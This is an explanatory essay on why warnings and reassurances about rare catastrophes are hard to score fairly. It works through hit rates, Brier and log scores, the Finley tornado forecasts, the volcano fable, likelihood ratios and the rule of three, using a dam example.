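# Why Catastrophe Warnings and Reassurances Cannot Be Scored Alike

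## What the asymmetry is, and how forecasts are scored

The asymmetry between warnings and reassurances makes forecasts of rare disasters hard to judge. Every year until a disaster happens, someone who says it won't happen that year is right, and someone who warns of it looks wrong. If the disaster kills everyone, nobody will be left to correct the record.

Suppose two engineers inspect the same dam every year. One, the warner, gives it a 1% chance of bursting in the next twelve months. The other, the reassurer, gives it a 0.01% chance. Their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but in nearly every year the people downstream see the dam hold and know only that the warner was worried and the reassurer wasn't.

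A warning is a claim that a disaster is likely enough to act on, with or without a stated probability. A reassurance is a claim that the disaster will not happen or is too unlikely to act on. Someone who warns that a dam has a 1% chance of bursting this year thinks it will almost certainly survive, but believes the risk justifies lowering the water or strengthening the wall.

The word "asymmetry" covers several separate problems. Forecasts of rare events are seldom tested, so a good forecaster and a bad one can have the same record for decades. Yes-or-no verdicts ignore the probabilities people stated, so they treat a forecast of 1% the same as one of 0.01%. Journalists and inquiries look back after disasters to find out who foresaw them, but hardly ever review the quiet years. No one would be left to score forecasts after human extinction, so people can only compare those forecasts where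 it hasn't happened. And a warning that people heed may prevent the disaster that would have proved the warner right. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For instance, writing down probabilities preserves the difference between 1% and 0.01%, but it doesn't help if no one survives to compare the forecasts.

This matters because people use track records to decide whom to believe about dangers that nobody has yet seen. In Scott Alexander's fable of a volcanic island, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a queen promotes the advisers who were confident that all was well and punishes those who raised the alarm. Both sides of the dispute over artificial intelligence appeal to track records. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, writes that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, while Matthews,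 in *The AI people have been right a lot*, draws the opposite conclusion.

### Recoverable and terminal catastrophes

A burst dam is a recoverable catastrophe. It may destroy a town, but people elsewhere survive to hold an inquiry and compare the two engineers' reports with what happened. After a terminal catastrophe, nobody is left to make that comparison.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) drew a similar line between "endurable" and "terminal" risks. His terms describe what happens to the victims, at any scale, so death is terminal for a person and genocide is terminal for a people. His class of global terminal risks also includes disasters that permanently cripple humanity without killing everyone. For scoring forecasts, the line should instead depend on whether anyone remains who can check them, since the survivors of a permanently ruined civilisation could still,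 in principle, read the old predictions and see who had been right.

Bostrom concluded that humanity cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because there is no chance to try again after the first error. He added in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction. The bettor loses if it doesn't happen and can't collect if it does. Forecasters who predict extinction risk their reputations in much the same way, since they can be discredited if they are wrong but nobody will be left to credit them if they are right. Cold Button Issues' forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes this point about doomsday preachers, whom living people can only ever see proved wrong, though readers of the post dispute what this implies about the size of the risk.

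### Verdicts and base rates

The simplest forecast is a yes-or-no prediction of whether an event will happen. Either prediction can turn out right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, illustrates them with an invented year of daily rain forecasts.

| | Rain fell | No rain fell |
|---|---|---|
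| **Forecast: rain** | 82 hits | 38 false alarms |
| **Forecast: no rain** | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives |

For disasters, a false alarm is a warning with no disaster after it, and a miss is a disaster that came without a warning. Of this forecaster's 120 announcements of rain, 38 were false alarms, or 32%. Of the 105 wet days, the forecaster missed 23, or 22%. The hit rate here is the share of all the yes-or-no forecasts that were right, which is 83% (82 plus 222, divided by 365). Meteorologists tend to call that figure "accuracy" and to use "hit rate" for the share of wet days that the forecaster caught, which is 82 out of 105, or 78%. The two figures are close in this example, but only the first includes dry days that were forecast correctly.

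The base rate is how often a given kind of event happens. For rain in the example, it is 105 days in 365, or 29%. For dams, Dupuis, de Melo and Rix (2023), in *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States*, combined a national inventory of dams with a database of failures and found 2,694 failures in 5,628,516 dam-years, where a dam-year is one dam in service for one year. That is about 0.048% a year, or one failure in roughly 2,100 dam-years. The warner's 1% is about twenty times this base rate, and the reassurer's 0.01% is about a fifth of it.

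This does not settle the engineers' disagreement. Dupuis and colleagues regard their rates as rough orders of magnitude, partly because old records are incomplete, and they count every recorded failure equally, regardless of the damage it did. The rate also varies with a dam's material and age. It is about 0.39% a year for timber dams and 0.18% for dams in their first five years, compared with 0.026% for dams between 20 and 50 years old. An engineer who has seen water seeping through this particular wall may have good reason not to rely on any of these averages.

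Dam-years measure exposure, the time during which the disaster could have happened and its absence therefore tests a forecast. Ten dams that have each stood for a century provide a thousand dam-years. A year in which the reservoir was empty for repairs does not count, because neither engineer's forecast could have been proved wrong.

### Why a probability is more than a verdict

Each engineer gives a probability, and turning it into a verdict requires a threshold, usually 50%. At that threshold, both forecasts become "no burst". *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this kind of scoring cannot distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of the threshold. A threshold of 0.5% would separate the engineers, but it would turn forecasts of 1% and 90% into the same verdict.

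Earthquake scientists use both alarms and probability forecasts. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) use a probability of 0.1% as their working example. They chose it to be comparable to an estimate of the chance, in the days before the L'Aquila earthquake in Italy, of a shock above magnitude 5.5 near where it struck. A forecast of "no earthquake" would have been wrong. The 0.1% estimate is harder to fault, because about one in a thousand such forecasts should be followed by an earthquake, and a single case cannot show whether this was the one.

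Checking probabilities takes many forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days and it rains on 70 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on only 50, the forecasts were too high. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau made an early check of this kind on 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

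A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 29% of days and says "29%" every morning will be almost perfectly calibrated over the years, but won't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A score should also reward forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones.

### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

Brier also worried that scoring corrupts forecasts. A forecaster who knows the scoring system may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather, and so may announce something other than what he believes. Brier's remedy, now called the Brier score, is the standard score for yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09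 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

To compare forecasters one takes the average over all their forecasts. In Brier's original illustration it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the ten forecasts averaged 0.095. A forecaster with no skill beyond knowing that frequency, who said 30% each time, would have averaged 0.21. (Brier's own figures are twice these, because he added the squared gap for "rain" to the equal gap for "no rain", so that his scale runs from 0 to 2.)

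To see why the score discourages tactical forecasts, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but states x. The score she should expect is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

Her forecast does not affect the first term on the right. The second term penalizes any gap between her forecast, x, and her belief, p, and is zero only when the two are equal. If she believes the probability is 70%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21. Forecasting 90% or 50% raises the expected score to 0.25, and forecasting 100% raises it to 0.30.

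A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper. Right-or-wrong scoring with the line at 50% is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% can expect the same score from saying 51%, 70% or 99%. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's 2025 review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the first clear statement of the general idea came in 1956 from John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp.

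Rules that look sensible can fail the test. One such rule scores a forecast by the gap between probability and outcome, without squaring it. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects a gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while one who believes 70% but claims certainty expects only 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. An international collaboration that tests earthquake forecasts ranked competing models using a score modelled on betting pools. Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is in general improper, meaning that even on average it need not favour the model that generated the data.

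### The log score and the likelihood ratio

The other common proper rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0, the logarithm of 1. Some writers, including Waghmare and Ziegel, put a minus sign in front so that lower is better. With natural logarithms, a forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it does not. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that Metaculus, a similar site, uses the log score.

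The Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities, so it scores forecasts of 1% and 0.01% almost the same. The log score depends on ratios, so if the event happens, the gap between those two forecasts' scores is as large as the gap between the scores for 100% and 1%. Under the log score, a forecaster who gave the event no chance scores minus infinity if it happens, and no later success can make up for that.

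The logarithm makes it meaningful to add up the scores for several events. Suppose a forecaster gave 70%, 50% and 90% to three outcomes that then occurred. If the events were independent, the forecaster in effect gave the whole sequence a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 31.5%, and the three log scores add up to the logarithm of that number. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the total measures how probable the forecaster said all the actual outcomes were.

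The likelihood ratio compares two forecasters, or two views of the world, by measuring how much more probable the evidence is according to one than according to the other. If Anna gave rain a 70% chance and Ben gave it 35%, and it rains, the ratio is 2 in Anna's favour. If it stays dry, the ratio is 65 to 30, or about 2.2, in Ben's favour. The difference between their log scores on any day is the logarithm of this ratio.

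The ratio also measures how much the evidence should change an onlooker's opinion. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two views after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Someone who first thought Ben's method twice as likely as Anna's to be the right one should think them equally likely after one wet day, and should favour Anna's by two to one after a second wet day with the same forecasts. If both forecasters gave an outcome the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, and if the probabilities were nearly the same, the odds hardly change.

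## Why always saying "no disaster" gives the best hit rate

When forecasts come without probabilities, people can only count how many were right. By that measure, someone who never predicts a rare event is very hard to beat. Meteorologists learned this in 1884 from a US Army sergeant's tornado forecasts.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an experiment by John Finley of the Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service. Twice a day from March to May 1884, Finley stated whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favourable for tornadoes, usually over an eight-hour period. He counted a "favourable" forecast as right if at least one funnel cloud clearly crossed the district in that time, and he reported success rates above 95%.

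Finley published monthly counts, which Murphy pooled into a single table.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: tornado** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| **Forecast: no tornado** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The monthly counts add up to these figures, although Murphy's reprint lists a total of 774 forecasts for March and the parts add up to 771. Finley was right on 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%. Someone who always said "no tornado" would have missed all 51 tornadoes but been right 98.2% of the time.

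If Finley had changed his 100 tornado forecasts to "no tornado", he would have lost 28 hits but avoided 72 false alarms, so he would have been right 44 more times. A forecaster who gives an event probability p expects to be right with probability p if she predicts it and 1 − p if she doesn't, so predicting it raises her expected hit rate only if p is above 50%. Finley's tornado forecasts came true 28% of the time overall, but tornadoes followed eight of his ten eight-hour warnings in May. For May's eight-hour periods, he was right 98.6% of the time, against 97.5% for always saying "no".

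A dam inspector might warn every year that a dam has a 1% chance of bursting that year. Even if the 1% is exactly right, people who treat each warning as a prediction that the dam will burst will find it wrong in 99 years out of 100, on average.

### What the critics proposed instead

Two months after Finley's paper, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied in the same journal. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reproduces his argument. Gilbert thought the forecasts showed encouraging progress, but he objected to lumping together predictions of tornadoes and predictions of no tornado as though they were equally difficult. He wrote that anyone could equal or beat Finley's percentages by always predicting no tornado, "without any study of the meteorological record".

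Gilbert's first remedy was to leave out the correct negatives. He divided the hits by the number of occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred:

28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 28 / 123 = 0.228.

Some of those hits could have been luck. If Finley had scattered his 100 warnings at random, about 1.8 of them (100 × 51 / 2,803) would have coincided with a tornado. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from both the top and bottom of the fraction, which gives (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8), or 0.216.

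The logician Charles Sanders Peirce took another route later that year, in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some share of the predictions and a guesser had made the rest, and asked what share would produce Finley's record. The infallible forecaster warns before every tornado and never otherwise. The guesser warns just as often before quiet weather as before tornadoes. Any difference between the two warning rates must therefore come from the infallible forecaster, and its size is the share Peirce wanted:

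28 / 51 − 72 / 2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

So Finley's record looks like that of someone who was given the right answer for about half his forecasts and guessed the rest. The new measures give a score of zero, or close to zero, to anyone who makes the same forecast every time.

| | Finley | Always "no tornado" | Always "tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 96.6% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Gilbert's first ratio | 0.228 | 0 | 0.018 |
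| Gilbert's ratio, corrected for luck | 0.216 | 0 | 0 |
| Peirce's score | 0.523 | 0 | 0 |

Gilbert's and Peirce's scores are far apart mainly because false alarms lower Gilbert's much more. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, with the same 28 hits, Gilbert's corrected ratio would have dropped from 0.22 to 0.13, but Peirce's score only from 0.52 to 0.50. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian weather research page, explains that quiet occasions are so numerous that false alarms are a tiny fraction of them, so for rare events Peirce's score comes close to the share of tornadoes that the forecaster caught. Someone who minds false alarms will prefer Gilbert's ratio, though someone who mainly fears a miss may prefer Peirce's score.

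Other critics distrusted any single-number score. According to Murphy, the German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen preferred to compare what happened after each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, a ratio of about 33 to 1. This is probably the clearest evidence that, although Finley's warnings were usually wrong, he issued them for places and times where a tornado was far more likely than usual.

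The counts are also open to question. Hazen, in *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, pointed out that a tornado just outside the district Finley had named would count against him twice, as a false alarm in one district and a miss in the next. Some tornadoes may also have gone unreported. For June 1885, Hazen counted 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses, which is 15% on Gilbert's first ratio. He raised the figure to 49% by giving partial credit for storms near the target and some weight to other destructive storms.

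The Signal Service seems to have preferred not to warn the public. After a tornado struck St Cloud, Minnesota, in April 1886, a newspaper reported that the bureau's rule was not to predict "cyclones", because nobody could tell where they would strike. The report is transcribed in Reshaping the Tornado Belt's *Saint Cloud Tornado Washington Signal Service Response*. Staff in the signal office had nonetheless made two predictions.

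Gilbert and Peirce had 51 tornadoes to work with. Their measures are of little use for comparing the two engineers, who have one dam. If one engineer warns every year and the other never does, both will have a Peirce score of zero after the dam bursts, since neither distinguished the bad year from the good ones. Before it bursts, the score can't be computed, because the formula divides by the number of disasters, which is still zero.

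### The volcano and the rock

Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, is about what happens to experts who are judged by their hit rate. In its fable of the volcanic island, wise men work out that the volcano has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting in any year, regardless of what it did the year before. The queen founds a society of vulcanologists to watch for the few faint signs that come before an eruption, such as a slight change in the colour of the lava. Some members study the volcano honestly, but others belong to a cult that secretly consults a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING" written on it.

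Occasionally an honest member thinks the lava looks odd and tells the queen, who asks the others. The honest ones say the question is hard, since the lava always looks odd in some way and this could be the exception. The cultists say there is nothing to worry about. When the volcano stays quiet, the queen punishes whoever raised the alarm, grumbles at the undecided and promotes the cultists. Her successors do the same, and after 500 years all the advisers are cultists. The lava changes, the sulphur smells different and the ground shakes, but the advisers keep checking the rock and telling the queen that all is well until the volcano erupts and everyone dies.

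The chance that such a volcano stays quiet for 500 years, giving the cult's method a perfect record, is 0.999^500, or about 61%. Over a forty-year career, the chance is 96%. A cultist who always says "no" has the same chance of a perfect record whether they study the lava every day or never look at it.

Alexander doesn't say how fast the cultists take over, but it could happen quickly. Suppose an honest vulcanologist raises a false alarm one year in twenty, and one false alarm ends a career. Only 36% of the honest members will last twenty years, while almost all the cultists will. If the society starts with equal numbers of each, and every new generation has the same mix as the survivors of the last, after a century there will be about 170 cultists for each honest member. The chance that the volcano will have erupted by then is still below 10%.

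Experts can come to always say "no disaster" without being dishonest. Alexander suggests that they may be lazy, or may fear the humiliation of being wrong when that answer would have been right. He also thinks selection alone could explain the pattern. False alarms are more common than misses, though they matter less, so people who never raise an alarm look more accurate over any reasonable period.

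Alexander concludes that experts who follow a simple rule make everyone else too sure of it. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that nothing will happen consults several experts, hears them all agree, and becomes 99.999% sure. That moves the odds from about 1,000 to 1 to about 100,000 to 1, which would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. But cultists give the same answer whether or not the volcano is about to erupt, so asking ten of them should leave the odds unchanged. Alexander distinguishes this problem from the familiar point that rare events sometimes happen.

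### Reassurers in real institutions

A British official is said to have had a record much like the cult's. He had worked in the Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950, and recalled that worriers came to him year after year with predictions of war. "I denied it each time," he said. "I was only wrong twice." *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) takes the story from a 1976 booklet by Thomas L. Hughes, a former head of the US State Department's intelligence bureau. Hughes wrote only that the man "reputedly" said this, so it may be apocryphal. At one forecast a year, two errors in 48 years would make a hit rate of 96%, about the same as Finley's.

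Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee counted its forecasts this way in December 1951, when it reviewed the assessments of Communist intentions it had made since January 1947. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Joint Intelligence Committee* reports that 33 had proved correct or had not yet proved incorrect, and that three had proved wrong, including the judgement that China would not enter the Korean War. A tally of 33 to 3 gives that error no more weight than any other and counts as successes forecasts that events may not yet have tested.

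Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, seems to have suffered for a false alarm much as the honest vulcanologists did. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an Arab attack was more likely than it would in October, but no attack came. According to Betts, who heard the account from the political scientist Michael Handel, Elazar lost credibility in his disputes with intelligence officers and complained that he could no longer argue with them effectively. When he was right in October, he couldn't persuade his colleagues. This is a single secondhand account, and the failure to foresee the October war had other causes too, but it shows that a false alarm can weaken the next warning even if nobody loses their job.

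Alexander doubts that a disaster will discredit the people who said it wouldn't happen, even if it leaves survivors. In another of his fables, the weatherman of a port town always says there will be no hurricane. Businessmen love him because he never tells them to cancel a voyage, and politicians do because the town prospers. When a hurricane sinks the ships, he calls it an outlier that even he could not have predicted and hints that his critics have ties to rival towns. His friends take his side at the inquiry, and he gets his job back.

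### When the simple rule is good enough

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Rock is Strong* that many of these experts are not really there to spot rare events. For example, Alexander says a rock reading "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" could replace a pillow shop's night guard who has learned to ignore every noise because it is always the wind. Mowshowitz answers that the shop mostly needs people to know it has a guard. The guard's presence deters robbers and satisfies the insurance company, and a rock would do neither. A guard who ignores odd noises will also still react when he hears things being smashed.

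Mowshowitz makes a similar case for Alexander's doctor, who tells every patient to take two aspirin and misses two or three serious illnesses in her career. He estimates that she sees about 160,000 people, at two patients an hour for forty years. If she misses three cancers and treatment could have saved two of those patients, she fails one person in 80,000 and spares all the others tests, worry and perhaps needless treatment.

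This explains why someone might sensibly pay the guard and the doctor. But their reassurances are still uninformative, which was Alexander's main point. A patient who feels better after seeing the doctor has learned nothing about her own chance of having cancer.

Mowshowitz also doubts that simple rules are right as often as Alexander supposes. Someone who dismisses every strange medical claim and is wrong once needs about a thousand verdicts to be right 99.9% of the time. "Nothing ever changes" is hard to apply because it isn't obvious what it implies about, for example, whether some country will become a dictatorship in the next ten years. If anyone is scoring a futurist's probabilities, giving every upheaval almost no chance will sharply lower his score when one happens.

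Mowshowitz blames the queen in the volcano example. She asked for warnings but rewarded people for never giving any, so her advisers learned what she wanted to hear. He suggests that she let others judge whether a warning was justified, and reward justified warnings even if no eruption follows. She should work out how often to expect alarms and become suspicious if many years pass without one. She could also keep three departments that don't talk to one another, give them other things to forecast to keep them in practice, and occasionally have someone dump strange-smelling material by the volcano to see who reports it. Most of these remedies test the advisers without waiting for an eruption, whereas a tally of right and wrong answers can't test them until one happens.

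Mowshowitz is less worried about false consensus. He argues that a listener who knows a rule is right 99.9% of the time should expect experts to follow it, so their agreement should barely change the listener's confidence. That is sound advice for someone who knows how the experts reach their answers, but the queen doesn't, because the cult keeps its rock secret and its members pass for vulcanologists. Mowshowitz thinks the danger is greater with a rule that is right only 90% of the time, because listeners can then become much too confident, though he adds that the experts' agreement does help confirm that the rule fits the case.

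Mowshowitz's best defence of the simple rule is his example of the weatherman. If the rule is right 99.9% of the time and the weatherman consults it weekly, a hurricane comes about once in twenty years. Mowshowitz suspects that the rival forecasters' warnings are little better than those of a shaman who throws bones. If a warning means only a 2% chance of a hurricane, the town may do better to ignore it and let the ships sail. If it means a 20% chance, he thinks the weatherman would deserve to lose his job for ignoring it. Finley's warnings, which were right 28% of the time, would have been worth having by that standard, though the right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much damage a warning can prevent.

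The 2% warning is still useful information, since it is twenty times the usual weekly risk. Whether to ignore it depends on what the hurricane would destroy. Mowshowitz makes an exception for disasters that would kill everyone, such as an engineered plague or an unsafe artificial general intelligence, for which he says the calculation "looks very different".

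## What probability scores show, and how slowly

A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to whoever states the right probability. For a rare disaster, though, that average depends on the few years in which the disaster happens, and most people never see one. Until such a year comes, a forecaster whose probability is too low usually scores better than one whose probability is right.

### Fair on average, unfair in most histories

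The two engineers' Brier scores for a single year are as follows (lower is better).

| | Dam holds | Dam bursts |
|---|---|---|
| **Warner (1%)** | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| **Reassurer (0.01%)** | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 |

Suppose the warner is exactly right about the risk, and the owners rebuild the dam to the same design after every burst. Over thousands of years the warner will average 0.009900 and the reassurer 0.009998, so the better forecaster gets the better (lower) score. But the reassurer scores better in 99 years out of 100, by about 0.0001 each time. In the one year when the dam bursts, the warner scores better by about twice the reassurer's combined lead from the other 99.

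The chance that such a dam holds for thirty years is 0.99^30, or 0.74. So even if the warner is exactly right, the reassurer has about a three-in-four chance of still being ahead after thirty years. That chance falls to one half after 69 years and to 37% after a century. If the reassurer is right, the chance of leading after thirty years is 99.7%. Either way, the people downstream should expect to see the reassurer ahead, so they learn little from the lead itself and need to know how large it is.

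### What a quiet year is worth

The likelihood ratio measures this. Let p be the warner's yearly probability of a burst and q the reassurer's. The warner gave each quiet year a probability of 1 − p, and so gave n quiet years in a row a probability of (1 − p)^n. The reassurer gave the same record a probability of (1 − q)^n. (Both engineers renew their forecasts every year, already knowing that the dam has held so far, so multiplying is legitimate even if one safe year makes the next more likely.) The ratio of warner to reassurer is therefore

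((1 − p) / (1 − q))^n.

For the dam, this is (0.99 / 0.9999)^n, which equals 1 / 1.01^n. Each quiet year favours the reassurer by 1.01 to 1, so thirty quiet years favour the reassurer by 1.01^30, or 1.35 to 1. Someone who first thought the engineers equally credible should now be 57% confident in the reassurer.

Reaching 10 to 1 in the reassurer's favour takes about 231 quiet years, far longer than either engineer's career, though a record covering many dams would reach that ratio sooner. A single burst favours the warner by p / q, or 100 to 1, and would take the same undecided onlooker from 50% to 99% confidence in the warner. If the burst came after thirty quiet years, the combined record would still favour the warner by 74 to 1. Nobody would reach that conclusion if the burst killed everyone who might have kept score.

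Nearly every year passes without a dam failure, which is slight evidence for the reassurer, while a rare failure would be strong evidence for the warner. If the warner's annual probability p and the reassurer's q are both small, it takes roughly 2.3 / (p − q) years without a failure for the evidence to favor the reassurer by 10 to 1. With estimates of 0.1% and 0.01%, that would take more than 2,500 years.

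### The choice of rule

If a warner gives a burst a 1% chance each year and a reassurer gives it 0.01%, the warner's gain from one burst outweighs the losses from about 463 quiet years under the log score, but only about 197 under the Brier score. After a burst, the log score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, whereas the Brier score barely separates them.

The choice of score can change who is ahead. If the warner is exactly right, the reassurer has a 13% chance of leading after 200 years under the log score and a 40% chance under the Brier score. The chance is higher under the Brier score because the reassurer can have missed one burst by then and still be ahead.

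Waghmare and Ziegel point out that although every proper rule ranks the true forecast first in the long run, different rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data. Suppose the engineers' dam is made of timber and has the average failure rate that Dupuis and colleagues found for such dams, 0.39% a year, so both engineers are wrong. The reassurer will win under the Brier score, being closer in absolute terms, with an error of 0.38 percentage points against the warner's 0.61. The warner will win under the log score, being closer in relative terms, having overstated the risk by a factor of 2.6 while the reassurer understated it by a factor of 39. For disasters, the log score's ranking is usually more useful, because the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand may decide whether anyone strengthens the dam.

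### Confident warnings get no such protection

The warner can cite the slowness of the evidence as an excuse only because 1% a year is a small probability. An alarmist who gives the dam a 50% chance of bursting each year would expect five quiet years in a row only one time in 32, while the reassurer is almost certain of them. Five quiet years therefore favour the reassurer over the alarmist by 32 to 1, and the warner over the alarmist by 30 to 1.

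The table gives the odds in favour of the reassurer's 0.01% against four bolder forecasts.

| Stated chance per year | After 5 quiet years | After 30 quiet years | Quiet years needed for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 to 1 | about a billion to 1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1.7 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 22 |
| 1% | 1.05 to 1 | 1.35 to 1 | 231 |
| 0.1% | 1.005 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 | 2,557 |

A warning with a deadline can be tested quickly, as can one with a high yearly probability. A forecast of "50% a year" means a 97% chance of a burst within five years. Someone who says "90% by 2030" loses to the reassurer by about 10 to 1 if 2030 passes quietly. If they then say "90% by 2040" and that fails too, the odds against them reach about 100 to 1. They can't defend themselves by saying that rare events take centuries to test, because they forecast that the event wasn't rare.

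Someone who says only that the dam will burst "sooner or later" has given no probability for any particular period, so no number of quiet years can count against them, and a burst shouldn't earn them much credit either. But a warner's estimate of a 1% chance each year becomes a bold claim over a long enough time, since it implies a 63% chance of a burst within a century and a 90% chance within 229 years.

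### The rule of three

The likelihood ratio compares two stated forecasts, but people often just want to know how high the risk could be if nothing has gone wrong so far. Statisticians use the rule of three for a rough answer. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its probability per trial could still be as high as about 3/n.

If the true probability of the event in each trial is r, the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If r were any higher, the chance of n trials without the event would be less than 5%.

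Thirty quiet years at the dam are therefore consistent with a risk of up to 10% a year (9.5% by the exact formula). That is ten times the warner's 1% and a thousand times the reassurer's 0.01%. It would take about 300 quiet years to lower the limit to the warner's figure and about 30,000 to lower it to the reassurer's. A reassurer who cites the thirty-year record as proof of a one-in-ten-thousand risk must be relying mainly on something else, such as knowledge of the rock or of similar dams.

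Doctors often face this problem. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications, provided the series included more than 30 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators also use the rule to put an upper limit on the estimated risk of side effects that did not appear in trials.

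The upper limit given by the rule of three is easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses dyes given to patients before X-rays. The standard dye causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000. A new dye has been given to 167 patients, and none has reacted. The observed frequency is therefore zero, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old dye. Neither figure is sensible to use when choosing a dye. Even the old dye would cause no reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time.

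Winkler and colleagues start instead from what a doctor might have believed beforehand, that the new dye was probably about as risky as the old one and, with 95% confidence, no more than five times as risky. After the 167 patients, the estimated risk for the next patient falls from 0.15% to 0.022%, with a 95% limit of 0.11%. Their main point is that the answer depends on the starting belief. With no events to go on, even the standard formulas for representing "no prior information" disagree, and their 95% limits for this record range from almost zero to 1.8%.

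The same method shows how the warner should respond to a quiet spell. If the original 1% estimate carried as much weight as seeing one burst in 100 years of watching similar dams, thirty more quiet years lower it to one burst in 130 years, or 0.77%. If it rested on much more experience, the estimate should hardly change.

Using the upper limit "to be on the safe side" can also make a danger look less likely. One of the three statisticians, Smith, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives in a trial screening programme. To work out how likely she was to have the disorder, her parents needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 4,300 for that rate, which puts her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. The statisticians' best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000,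 puts it at about 5%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should report everything they believe about a risk, with its uncertainty, and leave the caution to whoever makes the decision.

### Which years count

For a disaster, n in these formulas should count only years of exposure. If the reservoir was empty for ten of the thirty years, the ratio in the reassurer's favour is only 1.01^20, or 1.22 to 1. If the owners raised the water level five years ago and the warner's 1% refers to the new level, only five years count and the ratio is 1.05 to 1.

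Some years of exposure may also provide more evidence than others. Suppose the engineers agree that the dam can burst only in a great flood, and that one comes in 2% of years. The warner thinks the dam would then have a 50% chance of bursting, and the reassurer thinks 0.5%. Multiplying by 2% gives their yearly figures of 1% and 0.01%. A year without a flood is no evidence for either of them, because they disagree only about the wall. There is a 55% chance that thirty years will pass without a flood and so provide no evidence about the dispute. If a flood does come and the dam holds, that one year favours the reassurer by 0.995 to 0.5, or about 2 to 1, which is stronger evidence than thirty quiet years gave in the earlier calculation. The number of floods the dam has survived is therefore a better measure of its record than the number of years.

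They should also ask whether anyone would have noticed a failure. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling medical studies, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. A slow leak through a dam's foundations is easier to overlook than a burst dam, so a record with no leaks may only mean that nobody checked for them.

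### The limits of scores in the tail

The engineers' dispute takes centuries to settle, but it could in principle be settled because it concerns whether one yes-or-no event happens at about the stated rate. Many disaster forecasts instead cover a range of severities, such as how high a flood will rise or how many people an epidemic will kill. Proper scores have a deeper limitation in judging the tail of such a forecast, the part that covers the most extreme outcomes.

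Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under any proper scoring rule, subject to mild technical conditions, a forecast can have a badly wrong tail and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

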